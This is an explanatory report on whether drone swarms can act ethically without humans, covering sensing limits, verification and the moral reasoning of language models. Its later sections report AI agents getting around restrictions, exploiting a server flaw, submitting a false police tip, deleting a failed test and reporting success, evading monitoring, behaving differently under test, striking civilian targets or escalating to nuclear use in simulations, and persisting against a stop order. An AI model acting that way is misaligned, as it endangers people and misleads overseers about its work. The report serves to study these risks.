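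Information that matters ethically also needs an expiry time. Once it expires, the drones should be more careful about causing harm but shouldn't give up on a rescue. For example, a report that the ground below is clear may be valid for five seconds, after which the drone should assume that somebody could be there and hold on to its pack. A report that another drone is bringing life jackets to a family may be valid for ten minutes. If no confirmation arrives by then, the swarm should assume that the family is still waiting and send another drone.

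A broken link can also cause a swarm to exceed a shared risk budget. If a hill cuts communication between two groups of five drones, and each group goes on using the full 1 per cent, the total risk may reach 2 per cent. Giving every drone its own share of 0.1 per cent before take-off prevents this, because no drone can use another's share without a message. However, a drone cut off from the others then can't borrow 0.3 per cent for an urgent delivery, even if the rest are on the ground with their shares unused.

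### Who can stop a group without a leader?

A supervisor can stop a centralised swarm through the computer that gives the orders. In a decentralised swarm, the stop command must reach every drone. If each broadcast had a 60 per cent chance of reaching any given drone, and the losses were independent, a single broadcast would reach all the drones in a swarm of ten only 0.6 per cent of the time. Five broadcasts would reach all of them 90 per cent of the time, and ten broadcasts would do so 99.9 per cent of the time, but repeating the command doesn't help if a hill blocks the signal to a drone.

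Phillips and colleagues gave every drone a second, long-range radio that it used only to communicate with the ground. Each drone could brake by itself, but then had to hover until the ground station sent an all-clear. Rescue swarms should generally follow the same principle. Many people and devices should be able to stop a drone, because a needless stop usually does little harm, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. The experiment also shows that the latest human order isn't always the safest one, since the drones avoided a collision by refusing to complete an order to meet at one point.

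Software can limit what a drone does out of radio contact by making its permissions expire. A drone might need permission renewed every two minutes to drop packs near people, but be free to keep searching until its battery runs low. Giving every task the same expiry time would be a mistake, because a flood that knocked out the ground station would also halt the whole rescue.

People must also decide what "stop" means. Hovering works over an empty field while the battery lasts, but a drone that hovers above a motorway will fall onto the road when its battery runs out. The town therefore needs to choose landing places in advance. It should also allow a stop to cover only part of the swarm. An air ambulance pilot may need a square kilometre of sky cleared at once, and shouldn't have to halt searches on the other side of town to get it.

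### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program, or a model of it, meets an exact requirement in every situation the model includes, whereas testing covers only a sample of situations. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied it to a version of Winfield's experiment. They placed the robot, two people and the hole on a five-by-five grid, which left few enough possible situations for a computer to check them all.

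They proved that the robot always reached its destination. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because in some cases the hole lay between the robot and one of the people. They did prove a narrower result, that if the robot's stored data showed a person in danger and a safe path for the robot to reach them, the data would never show that person in the hole. This held for both people, although the robot might be expected to have to abandon one if both were in danger at once. The researchers explain that this was a coincidence of the layout and the robot's first move. A different way of choosing that move could have changed the result.

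Even a sound proof of this kind covers only the robot's data. If the sensors miss someone, that person falls even though the proof is correct. Fisher has said that verifying the decision-making part of a machine shows what the machine tries to do and why, not what it does. Ranked rules have a similar limit. In the study of the aircraft whose brakes failed, the researchers verified that the program behaves unethically only when none of its available options is more ethical. The proof can't show that the route planner offered every option a good pilot would have thought of.

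A proof about a model applies to real drones only if the model's assumptions are true of them. Li and colleagues collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and run-time checking. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the model itself. Only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception, and explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. These are the parts of a rescue drone most likely to fail in smoke or heavy rain, so a paper may prove that a drone never hits anyone but include little about whether the drone can detect people.

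The outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues show how such assumptions fail in practice. They had allowed 5 milliseconds for calculating each box of possible positions, but in the first flights it took up to 16, because the software started new rounds without checking whether it had time to finish them. Fixing this cut the longest time to 5.3 milliseconds. By their calculation, the drones' processors could have handled a swarm of 3,968, but the radio network would have failed at a much smaller size. Problems like these are easy to miss indoors. Of 330 recent papers they surveyed on swarms and groups of robots, only 8 per cent reported any outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent reported flying more than three drones outdoors.

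The perfect score in 140 forced collisions is strong evidence that the method works under the tested conditions, but it can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a million. Even if the tests were independent, a system that failed about 2 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all of them. The tests weren't fully independent, since drones flew together in the same weather.

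For a rescue swarm, engineers could reasonably hope to prove that the drones' shares of risk never total more than 1 per cent, even if every message is lost, or that a drone carries out any stop command it receives. They couldn't prove from the code alone that a flight the software rates at 0.1 per cent risk really is that safe. They also couldn't prove that the school deserves a priority of 4, only that the software applies the 4 as the town intended.

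Some assumptions can be checked during flight, such as the age of a message or the size of a GPS error. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) extends such checks from single drones to whole missions, for reconnaissance swarms assisted by language models. An inspector who receives a proof should therefore ask which assumptions it depends on, which of those the drones monitor in flight, and what the swarm does when one fails.

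## Can the swarm's sensors and classifiers establish the facts it needs?

A rule against dropping a pack within 5 metres of a person works only if the drone can locate people. A rule to save the most expected lives requires a headcount at each site and an estimate of how badly each person is hurt, and a rule to spare soldiers who surrender requires the swarm to recognise surrender.

A camera can capture more of the information needed to answer some questions than others. This table lists the questions roughly from easiest to hardest.

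| Question | What a camera can pick up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person? | Shape, warmth, movement | Someone lying still, under trees or in the dark |
| Who else is near? | People in the open | People indoors, in vehicles or about to arrive |
| Is the person hurt? | Blood, a missing limb, closed eyes | Internal injuries |
| Is the person armed? | An object in the hands | Whether it is a rifle or a tool |
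| Is the person surrendering? | Raised hands, a white cloth | What the gesture means |
| Is the person taking part in the fighting? | Position, movement, clothing | Purpose, orders, what happened an hour ago |

A better sensor or a closer look can often settle whether somebody is bleeding or holding a rifle, because these are physical facts. Whether somebody is surrendering or fighting also depends on what they intend, which no sensor measures. It is also hard for the software to establish that nobody else is nearby, because a street can look empty when the camera can't see the people in it.

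### Finding people from the air

Detectors (programs that mark where people appear in an image) find most of the people in standard test photographs taken in good light. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors of different designs on two collections of search-and-rescue images, and the detectors found about 75 to 89 per cent of the people in clear images. The researchers then altered the images to imitate disasters but did not change the confidence threshold at which each detector marks a person, just as a rescue team would leave it unchanged in flight.

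On the collection taken from lower altitude, one detector still found 86 per cent of the people in the heaviest simulated rain, but only 39 per cent in the thickest smoke and 6 per cent in the thickest dust. When the researchers cut the light to about a twentieth, which they compare to a dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either collection. One of them also found only 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night photographs, though these showed city streets, unlike the images it had learned from, so darkness may not be the whole explanation. After extra training on darkened images, it found 4 of the 759.

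People who lie still are also hard to find. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested detectors on footage of a trail that they hadn't been trained on. From 117 metres up, a standard detector included a walking person in red among its 16 most likely detections in up to 92 per cent of frames. It included a still person in earth-coloured clothes in at most 7.5 per cent of frames from 60 metres or higher. A bright vest raised the figure to as much as 100 per cent at 90 metres. The footage came from one site on two afternoons and can't separate the effect of clothing from those of height, pose and tree cover. The result is still worrying because an injured hiker may well be lying still in earth-coloured clothes.

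A program for detecting people performed worse in a real search than in tests. Venkat and Anjali report that the researchers Thomas Manzini and Robin Murphy ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had found 84 per cent of the people in a standard test collection, and 79 per cent of its detections had been correct. On the search footage, neither it nor a second program produced a useful lead. The detector missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

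Some false alarms are useful to rescuers. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 images that contained no people. When three of the detectors searched only for people, 63 to 79 per cent of their false alarms overlapped somebody's belongings. A rescuer who walks to a rucksack may have found the missing person's trail. The same mistake in a weapon could start an attack on the rucksack alone, or on someone who had come back for it.

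### Judging injuries at a distance

In November, the US military research agency DARPA ended a three-year contest in robotic triage. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final, which simulated a tornado striking an outdoor market. Some of the 54 casualties lay in basements and collapsed buildings, and others slumped in cars or wandered about asking for help. A University of Maryland team won $1.5 million with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots.

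According to DARPA's *Systems competition*, half of each team's score depended on how quickly and accurately its machines located and triaged casualties, whom human medics then treated. Winning shows that a team did better than its rivals, but not how often its assessments were right. Teams' scores also varied widely, from 0 to 728 points in the 2025 round.

Two other teams have published more detailed results. In *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026) tested drones and ground robots on 20 simulated casualties, using volunteers and manikins. The robots had to answer nine questions about each casualty, such as whether the person was bleeding severely. Using their sensors and recognition software alone, they answered 55 of the 180 questions and got 25 right.

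The team then added a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities drawn up with three emergency-medicine experts. The network can infer, for example, that somebody who has lost a leg is probably bleeding severely, even if the camera detected no blood. With the network, the robots answered 171 of the 180 questions and got 96 right, or 53 per cent of all 180.

That is a large improvement, but the number of wrong answers also rose, from 30 to 75. A medic who sees a blank on the form knows to go and look, but one who reads a wrong "no severe bleeding" may go to someone else. The robots located and assessed 19 of the 20 casualties. They were right about breathing trouble in 16 of them, but about severe bleeding in only 12.

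*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) also reports trouble with severe bleeding, one of the conditions for which a few minutes matter most. The best methods were right about head injuries 83.5 per cent of the time and torso injuries 75 per cent of the time, but they were right about severe bleeding only 50.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question.

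*ATRACT* (2026) is more optimistic, describing remote casualty assessment as "becoming technically feasible". Its system combines a search drone with wearable sensors and human oversight. Soldiers could put on such sensors before a battle, but few flood victims will be wearing them. In both tested systems, ground robots did most of the close examination. Rusiecki and colleagues point out that a drone's own movement can hide the slight chest motion that indicates trouble breathing. A swarm with only aircraft would probably do worse than these results suggest.

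### Recognising fighters, and the problem of bias

There is much less public evidence about military recognition systems. Recent studies mostly analyse how errors arise and rarely measure how often they occur.

Software can misjudge who is a valid target because it measures stand-ins for that legal category. Article 36, a British non-profit group, argued in 2019 that detecting a firearm isn't enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Software that recognises every rifle correctly could still mistake a shepherd armed against wolves for a fighter, or miss a commander who carries only a phone.

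Bias is a second source. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) suggest defining bias as skewed performance that leads a system to behave in unjustifiably different ways. They trace it to society, the development of data and algorithms, and how people use a system. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) gives the example of training data that over-represent certain regions, groups or types of conflict.

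The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) warns that assumptions about what an enemy looks like can lead a system to misidentify civilians as threats. The ICRC anticipates biases about disability, age, class, language and culture as well as gender and race. For instance, a system might treat a deaf man as hostile because he keeps walking after a shouted warning. SIPRI concluded in 2025 that developers can't remove bias entirely. They can reduce the harm with representative data and testing, and armies can restrict where they use a system and set rules for how it verifies targets.

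### What "95 per cent accurate" means in a town

Suppose a swarm surveys a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Its classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians. It therefore labels 95 fighters correctly but also labels 495 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters. Only about 16 per cent of the 590 people it labels as fighters are fighters.

Most of the classifier's flags are wrong because the town has 99 civilians for every fighter, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among fighters. In a test with 5,000 fighters and 5,000 civilians, the same classifier would flag 4,750 fighters and 250 civilians, and 95 per cent of its flags would be correct. A developer could honestly report that result, and a commander could wrongly expect it to hold in the town. For 95 per cent of its flags in the town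 to be correct, the classifier could misidentify only 5 civilians instead of 495, an error rate of about 1 in 2,000.

A human lookout with the same error rates would do no better. Knowing more about who is present before looking would help. At a base with 100 fighters and 100 civilians, the classifier would flag 95 fighters and 5 civilians. But the information that half the people there are fighters has to come from another source.

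An average can also hide bias. Suppose the town's civilians include 3,300 men of fighting age, and the classifier wrongly flags 11 per cent of them but only 2 per cent of the other 6,600. That makes 363 men and 132 others, or 495 people, so the classifier still gets 95 per cent of civilians right. Yet a civilian man of fighting age is more than five times as likely to be flagged as other civilians are. Article 36 raised a similar concern about "signature strikes", in which drone operators attacked groups of men for fitting a pattern, without knowing who they were. Testers would find such a difference only if they counted errors separately for each group.

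### Why a second drone may add little

A swarm can send another drone to check. If the second drone's mistakes were independent of the first's, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 flagged fighters and 25 of the 495 flagged civilians. About 78 per cent of the people flagged twice would be fighters. If a third independent drone checked those people, 99 per cent of the ones it flagged would be fighters.

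But drones that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If one drone classifies a shovel as a rifle, the next probably will too. In the extreme case, all three drones flag the same 590 people, and the share of fighters remains 16 per cent. Software that treated the three reports as independent would then calculate a 99 per cent probability that each of these people is a fighter, although 84 per cent of them are civilians.

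Using different models helps only when they fail in different conditions. In the mildest dimming that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested, one model found 45 per cent of the people in the high-altitude images while another found none, so a swarm using both would have had an advantage. In the dimmest images, all three models failed. Adding a different kind of sensor is more promising. A thermal camera doesn't need daylight, although people are hard to detect with it when the ground is as warm as they are.

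Shared blind spots matter in rescue too. In the earlier flood example, a camera that spots four out of five people made one pass over a square and found nobody, which lowered the estimated chance that the person was there from 30 to 8 per cent. A second independent pass that found nobody would lower it to under 2 per cent. But if the missing person is lying still in brown clothes, and the detector finds only 7.5 per cent of such people, two empty passes should lower the estimate only to about 27 per cent. In the dusk conditions in which all three detectors failed, it should stay at 30 per cent. Software that still assumed the four-in-five detection rate would abandon the square even though the chance that the person was there had barely changed.

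Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this failure "silent" because an operator can't tell a frame in which the detector missed everything from one that is really empty. They recommend telling operators the conditions in which a detector fails, and checking for those conditions in flight. Darkness is easy to check for, since a drone can measure the light.

### When a confidence score misleads

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right. A score can be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another. The correct score for a flag is 0.95 in the test with equal numbers of fighters and civilians but 0.16 in the town, even though the two images may be identical. Correcting the score requires knowing how common fighters are in the town, which often nobody knows.

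Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold at one location to allow a chosen number of false alarms. On images from new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. They then had a larger model on the ground re-examine the 16 most likely spots in each frame. This raised the share of people found from 45 to 54 per cent, but did not reliably reduce false alarms. At two frames a second, the combined system would still produce about 77 false detections a minute per drone, although many of these could be repeated detections of the same rock.

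A wrong output can also look normal. Hughes and colleagues used a program that estimates heart rate from video, and its results often seemed close to the true values. After the team had used it in the contest's first year, further analysis suggested that it tended to report between 72 and 78 beats a minute whatever the person's actual heart rate. A casualty in shock might have a pulse of 130, and a medic who read "75" could wrongly move on to someone else.

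### New places and deliberate deception

Tests can overstate how well a detector will work in new surroundings. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images in one version of a widely used mountain-rescue collection were exact copies of training images. In a collection of thermal images, they found frames from what appeared to be the same recording sessions in both the training and test sets. Their own small detector found 33 per cent of the people in that test, but only 12 per cent when they kept whole sessions out of its training. They treat this comparison as exploratory, but the difference is large enough that a buyer should ask how a developer chose its test images.

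Even a change of height can affect detection. In one setup, the standard detector found the walking person in 92 per cent of frames from 117 metres but only 4 per cent from 9 metres. A swarm trained to pick out targets in English woodland would therefore need new tests before it flew over a desert town, and probably again when the season or the uniforms changed.

An enemy has reason to find the conditions in which a classifier fails and deliberately recreate them, so error rates from tests with cooperative volunteers are likely to be too low. If deception in the town halved the number of fighters the classifier recognised, from 95 to about 48, while it still flagged 495 civilians, the share of fighters among those flagged would fall from 16 to 9 per cent. Deception can also make civilians or their property look like military targets. When every drone runs the same model, a deception that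 works on one may work on all of them. Rescue swarms seldom face an opponent, so success in rescue is weak evidence that similar software would work in war.

### Can patience make up for poor recognition?

Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, has argued that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves. A drone can wait, look again and move closer, even if it might be shot down. People also misidentify one another, especially when they are frightened or exhausted and have only seconds to decide.

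Comparing machines with real people instead of perfect observers is fair, but it requires data on human performance. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images* (Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues, 2021) tested people on counting targets in aerial images and noted how little research there was on human performance at such tasks. A proper comparison would give people and software the same images and time, and would count both the people each one missed and its false alarms.

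Arkin's argument holds for search. In 17 field experiments described by Venkat and Anjali, an autonomous drone found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert. It flew about 35 metres up, at 1 metre a second, and combined many thermal images to see past the leaves. Eight flights covered only about 6 hectares, and the method works only if people stay still and are warmer than their surroundings. Venkat and Anjali suggest using a fast pass with ordinary cameras to choose areas for a slow thermal one. A false alarm wastes minutes and a crash destroys a drone, so many mistakes are acceptable as long as the swarm doesn't stop searching an area too soon.

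The argument holds only partly in triage. A robot can enter a building that may collapse, and the robots built by Hughes and colleagues used a loudspeaker to ask casualties to keep still for a measurement. But a bleeding casualty can't wait for repeated scans. Current systems are accurate enough to suggest whom a medic should check first, but not to identify who doesn't need checking.

In war, waiting helps a drone establish physical facts that don't change while it looks again, such as whether a distant vehicle is a tank or a tractor. It also helps when a man seems to be raising a rifle, because the drone can hold its fire and find out whether he is, risking only itself. But if the swarm is guarding a convoy, waiting puts the soldiers in the convoy at risk.

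A swarm that can wait has good reason to hold back when it is unsure, but waiting often won't establish the facts that would justify attacking a person. For example, another hour of video won't reveal why someone stole weapons from a base. There is also no public evidence that any classifier can distinguish fighters from civilians with an error rate near the 1 in 2,000 needed in the town.

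## Can current AI models weigh moral considerations reliably?

A swarm with perfect sensors would know exactly who was on the factory roof, who was on the car and how much danger each person faced, but it would still need a way to compare their claims. Hand-written priorities do this only for situations that somebody foresaw. For other situations, the obvious candidate is a large language model, an AI system that learns from text, and often images, and can follow instructions, reason in words and direct other software.

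To make ethical decisions without a human, a model would have to give a good moral argument, choose the same way whenever the morally relevant facts are the same, and act on its choice throughout a long task. Language models have done best at giving arguments, but being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at the others.

### Giving a good moral argument

*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. But these ratings measure readers' impressions, and a fluent answer can persuade readers even if it misses the fact that should decide the case.

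*MoReBench* (2025) is a test that grades the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios and weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The model advises a person in some scenarios and acts alone in others, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For the flood, one criterion might be that the reasoning mentions the woman's higher risk, and another that it explains why eight smaller risks do or don't outweigh it. A second language model checks the reasoning against each criterion. The researchers tested 14 models from 2025.

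| What the criteria covered | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81% |
| Reasoning clearly | 54% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 53% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 48% |

The models did worst at weighing considerations, which is the skill a swarm would most need. Even the best model met only 65 per cent of the criteria for this. The researchers also found that two Claude models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Such advice might help a committee, but it wouldn't tell a drone carrying one life jacket where to take it.

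However, when experts wrote what they considered high-quality arguments for 30 of the cases, those arguments averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on the test's overall score, where a perfect answer gets 1. Good human reasoning therefore also leaves out much of what the criteria cover, so the test results don't show that the models reason worse than philosophers.

Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, which is a reason not to infer moral skill from other skills. Newer models' progress in mathematics therefore doesn't prove that they are better at moral reasoning, though they may well be.

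The researchers also told the models to reason using particular ethical theories. On average, the models scored about 65 per cent for utilitarianism and 66 per cent for Kant's ethics of duty, but only 58 per cent for Aristotle's ethics of virtue. For Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that favoured the woman on the car, scores ranged from 41 to 72 per cent depending on the model. A rescue service that wrote an ethical theory into the instructions could therefore get quite different reasoning from two products, even if both accepted the instruction.

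### Choosing the same way when the wording changes

A model's moral argument is of little use if the model would argue equally well for the opposite choice when the question is reworded. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people, starting with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger *omission bias*, usually preferring inaction to action, when doing the most good meant breaking a moral rule.

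A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", while the people didn't. Such a model might answer "no" to "Should the drone leave the car and fly to the roof?", which keeps the drone at the car, and "no" to "Should the drone stay with the car?", which sends it away. If this happened in 15 floods out of 100, whoever phrased the question would have unknowingly decided what the drone did in those 15. Ethical theories give different answers about whether the drone should leave the car, but none of them makes the answer depend on how the question is phrased.

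Cheung and colleagues found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. Developers may therefore be able to reduce them, and the rates measured in those models may not apply to today's.

The effect of omission bias on a rescue swarm would depend on what its engineers define as doing nothing. A biased model might keep a drone circling a field it has already searched if the default is to continue the current task, but it would send the drone home if the default is to return unless the model decides otherwise. In a weapon, inaction usually means not firing. Wrongly holding fire is safer for civilians than wrongly firing, but not always for the soldiers the weapon protects.

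A simple precaution is to ask the model every question in two opposite forms and refer the case to a person if the answers conflict. This would catch a model that says "no" to everything, but not one that makes the same mistake both times.

Experienced medics disagree about hard triage cases, so DARPA's In the Moment programme explores whether software can choose as a trusted decision-maker would. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models Are Alignable Decision-Makers*, involving six attributes of decision-makers. These included fairness and a concern for moral desert, the idea that some casualties deserve help more than others because of what they have done. The researchers could shift the choices of several language models towards a given attribute using instructions alone.

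An instruction can make a model give more weight to what people morally deserve. This is encouraging for a town that has already agreed on a policy, since it suggests that a model can follow the policy in short written cases. It doesn't help the town choose a policy, because the instruction will work equally well whether or not rescuers ought to consider what people deserve.

### Strikes on civilians in simulated wars

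War puts more pressure on a model's choices, and the law of war provides at least one clear standard for judging them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 30 simulated crises each. Each crisis was an air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East among six unnamed countries, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30 and received a summary of the others' actions.

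Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, and five were on dual-use targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power plant. The other five were on targets that Drinkall classed as civilian: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. A run counted as a breach of distinction if any country chose even one of these last five strikes.

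Drinkall also built a scale of civilian harm, assigning each type of dual-use or civilian strike the average number of casualties in three real attacks from the past ten years. The averages were 5 for the bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for the hospital. A model's harm score is the average of these figures across all the dual-use and civilian strikes it chose.

| Model | Runs with a civilian target struck | Civilian strikes per run | Harm score, turns 1–4 | Harm score, turns 10–14 |
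|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| All three | | 1.96 | 16.5 | 27.7 |

The average dual-use or civilian strike became more harmful as the crisis went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 to 27.7. The score is not a count of deaths, and a few extreme choices can change it a lot. For example, ten strikes on bridges have an average score of 5, and adding one strike on a hospital raises it to 23.6. The region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes.

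The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. Each run allowed 252 actions, with six countries taking three actions each per turn for 14 turns. Picking at random from the list would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets, and even LLaMA averaged fewer than four. But distinction prohibits attacks on civilian targets, so striking hospitals less often than chance still violates it. Poor recognition doesn't explain these strikes, because the list named each target. A hand-written rule like those in Arkin's ethical governor would have blocked all five actions against civilian targets every time.

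Drinkall acknowledges the experiment's limits. Offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures don't account for warnings, the time of day or how crowded a place is. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have struck fewer civilian targets or become less tolerant of harm as the war went on. The models played governments at war rather than directing drones, and nobody had adapted them for military use. Newer models have replaced all three. The experiment shows that these models sometimes broke a clear rule in a long simulation, but not how often a current model would.

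### Crisis games with later models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have also overtaken these three. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

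Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or something more severe, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. At most they reduced the violence. Three games included all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two the game's accident rule randomly replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one.

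Deadlines seemed to strongly affect GPT-5.2's decisions. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. The result is still relevant to drones because their batteries limit flight time. A model that chose well in untimed tests might choose differently with four minutes of power left.

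The games also show that a model's choices can differ greatly from its stated reasoning. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 described an expanded nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets". An officer who read only the reasoning might have thought both models were careful.

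Payne cites 2024 research in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. League and Dawson, who ran their own wargame with AI players, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows the cause. It could be the stories of war in the training text, the options players are given or the way a game rewards winning, so the finding does not establish that models are more warlike than people in general. Each cause would need a different remedy, and only the first would necessarily still affect a model used in a drone.

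### Acting on the choice over a long task

A model directing a swarm would have to keep acting for hours and would meet obstacles that its instructions didn't mention, whereas a model in a wargame only picks from a list of options each turn. The best evidence about how models behave over longer tasks comes from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with real software over many steps.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world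 impact.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website contained no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records list the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

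The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the Anthropic report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Most people wouldn't need to be told not to send invented evidence to murder detectives. A swarm's instructions will have similar gaps. They might forbid dropping packs near swimmers but not hovering so low that air from the rotors pushes a child's raft away from the bank.

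Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some persistence is useful in a flood, because a drone should look for another route when smoke blocks the first one. But it shouldn't look for a way into airspace that a supervisor has closed for an air ambulance. The smoke and the closure both obstruct the drone's task, and a model has to recognise which one it may get around.

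These cases were picked from a great deal of use, so they don't give a failure rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, around 2 per cent contained a severe case of misrepresenting success and around 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. A rescue drone could fail in the same way by skipping a flooded wing of the school and reporting the building as searched. The other drones would then lower their estimate of the chance that anyone was inside, and none would go back. The 2 per cent rate may not apply to drones, but if it did, a flood with 200 search tasks would produce about four such false reports.

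A model can also identify an action as potentially harmful and carry it out anyway. After some of its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation wasn't a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic said its models always kept to the exercise they were given and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to attack. That is reasonable reassurance for office use, but less so for an armed swarm, because its operators have told it to attack.

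Sometimes a model errs in the other direction and puts its own moral judgement above an instruction. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a scenario in which Claude flagged that a new AI model seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected the concern and told Claude to stop, but it kept raising the alarm. Researchers had constructed the scenario to test for this behaviour, and many readers will think Claude was right. But the same disposition could lead a drone to resist a correct order because it has the facts wrong. A drone that tells its supervisor "there are people on that bridge" and then obeys is much easier to work with than one that acts on that belief against the order.

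Training can improve such behaviour. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog in the summer of 2026 reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. It also describes simulated jobs in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Because failures keep appearing in new forms, it is hard for developers to know whether they have found them all.

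### What a model takes the test to be about

Nearly all this evidence comes from tests, and models often recognise that they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

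The same confusion could affect simulated wars. A model that takes a nuclear crisis game for a test of strategy may play to win, just as people sacrifice armies in board games without being cruel. If so, the results of Payne and Drinkall would overstate how aggressive the models would be in a real crisis. But an army would be unwise to rely on that explanation without evidence, since a model might also mistake a real attack for an exercise.

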